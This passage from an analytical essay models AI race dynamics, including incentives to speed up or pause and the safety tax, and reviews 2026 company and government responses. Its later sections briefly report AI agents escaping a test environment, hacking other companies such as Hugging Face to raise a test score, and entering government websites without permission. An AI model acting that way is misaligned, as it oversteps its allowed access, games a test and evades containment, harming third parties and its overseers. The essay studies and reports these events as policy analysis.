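Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If Gan first makes each company count all the harm its research causes, removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A company that counts a third of the harm needs only a third as good a reason to speed up. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 percent of the gap.

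These shares depend on the danger Gan assumes. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for only 44 percent on average, and uncounted harm becomes the larger cause. Gan's assumptions also partly determine the contest's importance, because Gan made it strong enough to reproduce the 18-month pace from an example by the AI Futures Project.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a company alone cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. Shared danger makes the rivals slow down a little, but they keep racing because they want the prize.

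Gan's model also gives a reason to hurry through a dangerous period. Some of the danger comes from training stronger systems, and some from using dangerous ones. A slower company gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also spends longer at each level. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

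This problem grows as the race gets shorter. In an 18-month race, at the racing pace, an extra month of safety research reduces the total hazard by 10.8 percentage points, but the longer exposure adds back 2.6. If the same danger is packed into nine months, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4, so the net benefit of a month's delay is little more than half as large. If the contest is otherwise unchanged, the companies in the shorter race put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. A faster intelligence explosion could therefore weaken the incentive to slow down, even though each month would be more dangerous. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the race. If it continued afterward, the companies would have less reason to hurry.

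Gan assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, which makes those months 15 times as dangerous on average as the earlier ones. A company free to change its speed might race for the first fifteen months and then slow down, or it might hurry through the last three. The model can't show which, because each company keeps the same research share throughout.

### Whether competitors notice the danger

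The companies in these models know how dangerous their systems are. Real competitors may disagree about this until a disaster happens, and those who see little danger have no reason to slow down.

Smaller accidents could convince rivals to slow down. Tan doubts that such "warning shots" would slow a race towards AGI, because the winner would still take everything. He also points out that competition between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. But warnings about a future system are less persuasive than an accident that everyone has seen.

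The essay's game suggests that a shared warning could make a pause easier to reach. If an accident convinced both countries that the chance of disaster was 30 percent rather than 15 percent, the trust they needed to pause would fall from 63 to 26 percent. Each would also have to know that the other had drawn the same lesson. An accident that one side kept secret, or blamed on its rival's incompetence, would do much less to help them cooperate.

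Fear of a rival's incompetence can even make a company speed up. Suppose a company thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for the company, being the one to deploy is worth an extra 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 100, on top of any prize. Tan calls this extra value the saviour premium, and it doubles if the loss doubles. Tan finds similar reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, greater danger makes both hurry.

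Laboratory evidence also gives little reason to expect shared danger to slow rivals down. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* responded only weakly to higher risks to their own earnings, and people may respond even less to a danger they share. But the players did respond to each other's choices, which suggests that seeing a rival slow down might work better than hearing a high estimate of the risk.

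Slower progress before the most dangerous period would leave more time for warnings and for governments to act on them. It would also give more competitors time to catch up, so its net effect on the pressure to race is unclear.

Tan proposes putting part of the danger back on the individual developer by making it legally liable for harm its system causes. Only the company that deployed would pay, not the one that waited, so this cost would not cancel out. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of liability would have to deter the company before it deployed.

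### Where the safety tax might peak

The danger also depends on the safety tax, which is the extra time, money or performance a developer must give up to keep a system safe. There are good reasons to expect this tax to be highest at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI is somewhat better than the best humans but not yet far beyond them.

An AI about as capable as a human has few ways to cause an existential disaster by itself. It would struggle to build an independent base of power, and it would need enormous computing power to run a secret research lab. It might try to steer a leading AI company from within, but the company could look for signs of this and would still control the hardware.

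At the other extreme, a strong superintelligence might be easier to make safe than its predecessors. By then, earlier AI systems could have worked out much of the theory of supervising and aligning more capable ones. Competitors would understand the dangers better and might have AI tools to help them reach agreements.

The period in between lacks these advantages, and AI may automate capability research sooner than safety research. It is easier to measure whether a new training method improves a test score than whether it makes an AI trustworthy, so AI systems can practise capability research more easily. Capabilities could then advance at the pace of AI systems while safety still depended on slower human judgement.

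This argument is weakest early and late in AI development. An early AI that did much of a company's research might pass hidden flaws on to its successors, so the company would have to bear the safety tax before the danger was obvious. Later, judging what is safe may require philosophical skill, and AI could remain poor at questions without clear right answers. A new type of AI could also make earlier safety methods useless, and a falling safety tax doesn't help a developer that has already lost control of its AI.

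If the race does peak between the first transformative AI and superintelligence, competitors will need the most restraint while AI is speeding up AI development. AI tools for safety research and for monitoring agreements would then do the most good if they were ready before that period began.

### When pressure and danger peak together

Competitive pressure and danger are most likely to peak together if the race is decided in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Getting a month ahead would then add most to a competitor's chance of winning just as its systems became hardest to control. Safety work would probably be falling behind, and rivals would know least about each other's progress because the best models would still be internal. They would then slow down only if the danger were extreme and obvious to everyone.

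If the first transformative AI settled the contest, the pressure to race would peak before that point, and the danger would peak later, when the winner built superintelligence. With no close rival, the winner could accept slower progress for the sake of safety, although nobody could force it to do so.

Competitive pressure could also outlast the danger. If AI solved most safety problems before anyone reached strong superintelligence, competitors might still race hard to get there without causing much risk.

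A successful slowdown would be harder to interpret, because companies that could watch each other might slow down through the most dangerous months while remaining as eager to win as before. They would then hold back only as long as they stayed afraid and kept monitoring each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a fall in the hazard can return the companies to a situation where racing is the only stable outcome. Gan finds a milder version of this effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same pace, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 percent.

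## What companies and governments have done as AI speeds up AI research

AI began to speed up AI research noticeably in 2026, so we can now compare models of the race with what companies and governments have done. The first-peak and rising-pressure views differ only in what they predict after the first transformative AI, so we need to work out which stage 2025 and 2026 belong to before we can interpret the record of those years.

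### How far the acceleration has gone

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

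The main public evidence for this conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

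Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. The redactions are also a small sign of competition, because Anthropic would have had less reason to make them if it did not mind its rivals catching up.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

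1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery on the same computers takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
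3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. She adds that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

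Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's first regular estimates of how much of its research AI leads. Its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, and worked with people on more than 90 percent, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. But Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

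Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

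This evidence doesn't show whether the first transformative AI has arrived. Open Philanthropy says one way AI could be transformative is by doing all the work of human scientists in developing another transformative technology, and leading a quarter of the work at one company is much less than that. METR's figures also cover well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how closely they reflect what AI can do in the wider world. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

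Someone who expects a silent intelligence explosion could object that this is the wrong test, because economic statistics may not show an industrial revolution until superintelligence is already close. Still, by the definition used here, the leading companies seem to have entered AI-accelerated development before anyone has built transformative AI. Any increase in pressure during 2026 could therefore lead to an early peak or be the start of a longer rise that continues towards superintelligence.

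### Money and speed

The leading companies have more to gain each year. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8 times a year. By late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu writes that Anthropic, in its leaked IPO prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

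In the formula r = Δp × V / L, this money raises both V and L, since a company worth a trillion dollars has a lot to lose in a disaster. It intensifies the race only if investors would punish a company more for falling behind than for taking risks. About 40 percent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so governments have a stake too. A slowdown that weakened those expectations would be expensive even if every company joined it.

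New models also arrive faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twelve hours, with a very wide margin of error. Anthropic presented its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, two months later. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the new model's gain on the capability index at about 8 points, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months.

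Faster releases leave less time for testing. If outside experts had spent three months testing Opus 4.5 after its release, its successor would have come out before they finished. Brundage reported that testing time before releases had already shrunk by 2025.

### Safety work that depends on rivals

How a company responds to a specific warning is better evidence of how intensely it is racing than its revenue or release dates. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI accepted a risk its own staff had pointed out. But one case can't show whether executives were more willing to accept such risks in 2026 than in earlier years.

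The companies' safety commitments also allow for competition, since the clauses Brundage found let a company relax its safeguards if others do. Rivals also seem to affect how Anthropic uses its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic says it would expect its published measurements to change if companies coordinated their pace, presumably with a larger share going to safety.

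The 6 percent is conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capabilities research if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Even so, it is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed for a racing company and far below the 25 percent minimum that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

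### Close rivals and national controls

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Other estimates put the Chinese models three to six months behind. Because progress is now faster, Chinese companies could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability widens.

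The United States and China have both tried to limit what the other can use, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count as a mark of racing. American controls had mostly covered chips shipped to China, so Chinese companies rented chips in data centres elsewhere. Since November 19, 2026, operators have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to The Business Times.

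China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and is partly meant to prevent misuse. Neither China nor the United States has consistently acted as though a few months would decide the race. The United States had repeatedly loosened its chip controls before tightening them again, and China's draft would leave most of its AI technology free to export.

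American officials were talking about winning the AI race before AI began speeding up AI research. Fortune (2025) described Trump's adviser David Sacks and two colleagues as pushing for rapid deployment and minimal regulation. Supporters of that approach argued that if superintelligence was inevitable, the United States should reach it first. In September 2026, Trump ordered the federal government to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The order may have made the prize sound larger, but officials already favored speed, so it is little evidence that pressure rose in 2026.

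### The first calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic asked in *When AI builds itself* for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wanted any pause to be verifiable. The essay said that engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, but that AI could not yet develop its own successor without people.

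On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had then broken into at least two other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that month. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signers did not promise to slow down themselves. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from doing so.

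This is direct testimony from people inside the race, though a company also benefits from blaming its rivals for its own haste. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. But the signers included researchers as well as executives, and some went further than their employers. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

### OpenAI's pauses

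OpenAI slowed down on its own, before any agreement required it to. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September it disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission, and it again paused training of its most advanced models. It also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

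In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposed a lasting requirement that companies document the safety of advanced reinforcement learning before continuing it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documents would become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that companies use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because nobody can yet make such a case for AI as rigorously as in those industries.

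Altman had earlier told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement could be difficult. He also reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing, because it can use the freed computers to serve paying customers. There is no sign that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage makes the pauses weaker evidence of sacrifice.

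### From Amodei's first essay to his second

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one that did not depend on anyone else.

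Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one of his reasons. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might take over the entire internet. His essay is therefore evidence that fear of disaster was rising along with progress, but not that Anthropic had become less eager to lead.

By Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken further steps on its own. To improve security and alignment, it had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of learning from large amounts of data) from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

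He also proposed laws that would bind every frontier company, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days instead of 14.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says the two men would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure, but offered to work with OpenAI on it. The proposal has no effect until companies agree on how to measure progress.

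### What governments asked for

The US government's first response was a voluntary framework that lets it review advanced models. The main companies accepted the framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration kept the text secret, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or what would count as too dangerous.

The White House accord of September 29 was public but only a page long. It called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Every signatory took on the same duties, so signing put none of them at a disadvantage. The United States also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

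On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If superintelligence comes as soon as Cotra's extrapolation suggests, negotiations that begin in 2027 may finish too late.

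### The price of each step

Lifland estimated the delays from Anthropic's pretraining pause and waiting period. Axios reported the length of OpenAI's August pause, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the dates of its September pause.

| Step | Cost in time | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" petition | None | Yes, it asked for an international effort |
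| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks for some training | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days for its most capable models | No |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not announced; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No fixed delay | No |
| White House accord | None | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks of pretraining, but a median of 2 to 3 days in reaching dangerous capabilities | No |
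| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks before AI automates all AI research and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | No |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all American companies | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same milestones | Yes, it needs a law |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | None yet | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | Yes |

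A six-week delay in pretraining slows Anthropic's progress very little because its researchers can keep looking for better methods and use them when pretraining starts. Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. The 14-day wait would slow progress more because it would delay every round in which one AI helps build the next.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that Anthropic's restraint sets the company back by more than the delay alone, because it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This reassignment could slow Anthropic for much longer than six weeks, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days does not include it.

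### Too slow for China or too small for the danger

Opponents of a slowdown, including some American officials and AI companies, fear that if the United States slowed down alone, it would lose the lead to China, whose companies release models that anyone can download. Amodei, who shares some of this fear, rejects stopping or pausing AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

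This objection is weak against what Anthropic has done so far, because a delay of 2 to 3 days is only about 1 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. A 60- to 90-day wait is more serious. If it caused a 3.5- to 5-month delay in reaching AI that can do nearly all office work, and China kept its pace, it would use up more than half of a six-month lead.

*How to pace the US frontier*, however, argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. This is plausible if Chinese companies depend heavily on American ones, but much less so if they make their own discoveries. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

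Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Zvi argues that Anthropic also encourages competitors to race to superintelligence, and that even its best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks embedded evaluators and waiting periods are useful, but the slowdown he considers necessary is far longer than the American lead.

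His group's example shows how much risk a rival can lead even cautious people to accept. Using illustrative numbers, the group supposes that AI would take 1.5 years to get from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance that AI irreversibly takes over would be 75 percent. With strict safety rules that still kept the United States ahead of China, it would fall to 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent per month for each of three leading companies. The group would set the limit that high only because it assumes China might not slow down, so it prefers an international agreement.

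### Which view the record favours

Most of what companies and governments have done fits both views. Companies would earn more, spend more and release models faster as they approached either the first transformative AI or superintelligence. The export controls also fit both views, and governments have military and commercial motives for them as well.

The best evidence for the first-peak view is that companies began to slow down and governments began to write rules soon after AI sped up AI research. If that speed-up counts as the first transformation, the pressure to race may have started to ease, as the view predicts. But OpenAI slowed down after its models broke out and its agents exceeded their instructions. Even a company under the same pressure to race would slow down once hurrying became more dangerous. The accord and the voluntary framework also leave the winner's reward as large as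 before.

The pauses count against the strongest form of the rising-pressure view. Aschenbrenner expected a country with a two-month lead to have no margin for safety. American companies may be less than two months apart, yet OpenAI paused some of its training twice and Anthropic delayed its next model. OpenAI's response also suggests that warning shots can slow a race, at least for a few weeks, though Tan doubted that they would slow one at all.

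What we can infer from Anthropic's delay depends on how much time Anthropic thought it would lose. In Gan's model, a company accepts about 2.5 percentage points of extra risk to gain a month. Even a company racing that hard would give up three days to lower the risk by more than about 0.25 points. If Anthropic expected to lose a full six weeks, the same company would need a reduction of about 3.5 points. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", which suggests he thought it set Anthropic back more than Lifland's model implies.

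The steps that delay a company most are the ones that depend on its rivals. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Anthropic's delay amounts to days or weeks. His essays show that competition limits what a worried company does by itself while progress is accelerating, which modestly favours the rising-pressure view over the claim that the race has already begun to calm down. They don't show that he would accept a high risk to win, because slowing down alone might achieve little if a rival built a dangerous system anyway.

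Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but Anthropic will wait only 14 days as long as its rivals don't have to wait at all. Part of the difference may be caution about an untested policy. If Anthropic lengthened its own wait as AI took over more of its research, without a law or an agreement, that would be good evidence that competitive pressure was easing. If it shortened its wait while still asking for a longer one for every company, the pressure would probably be rising.
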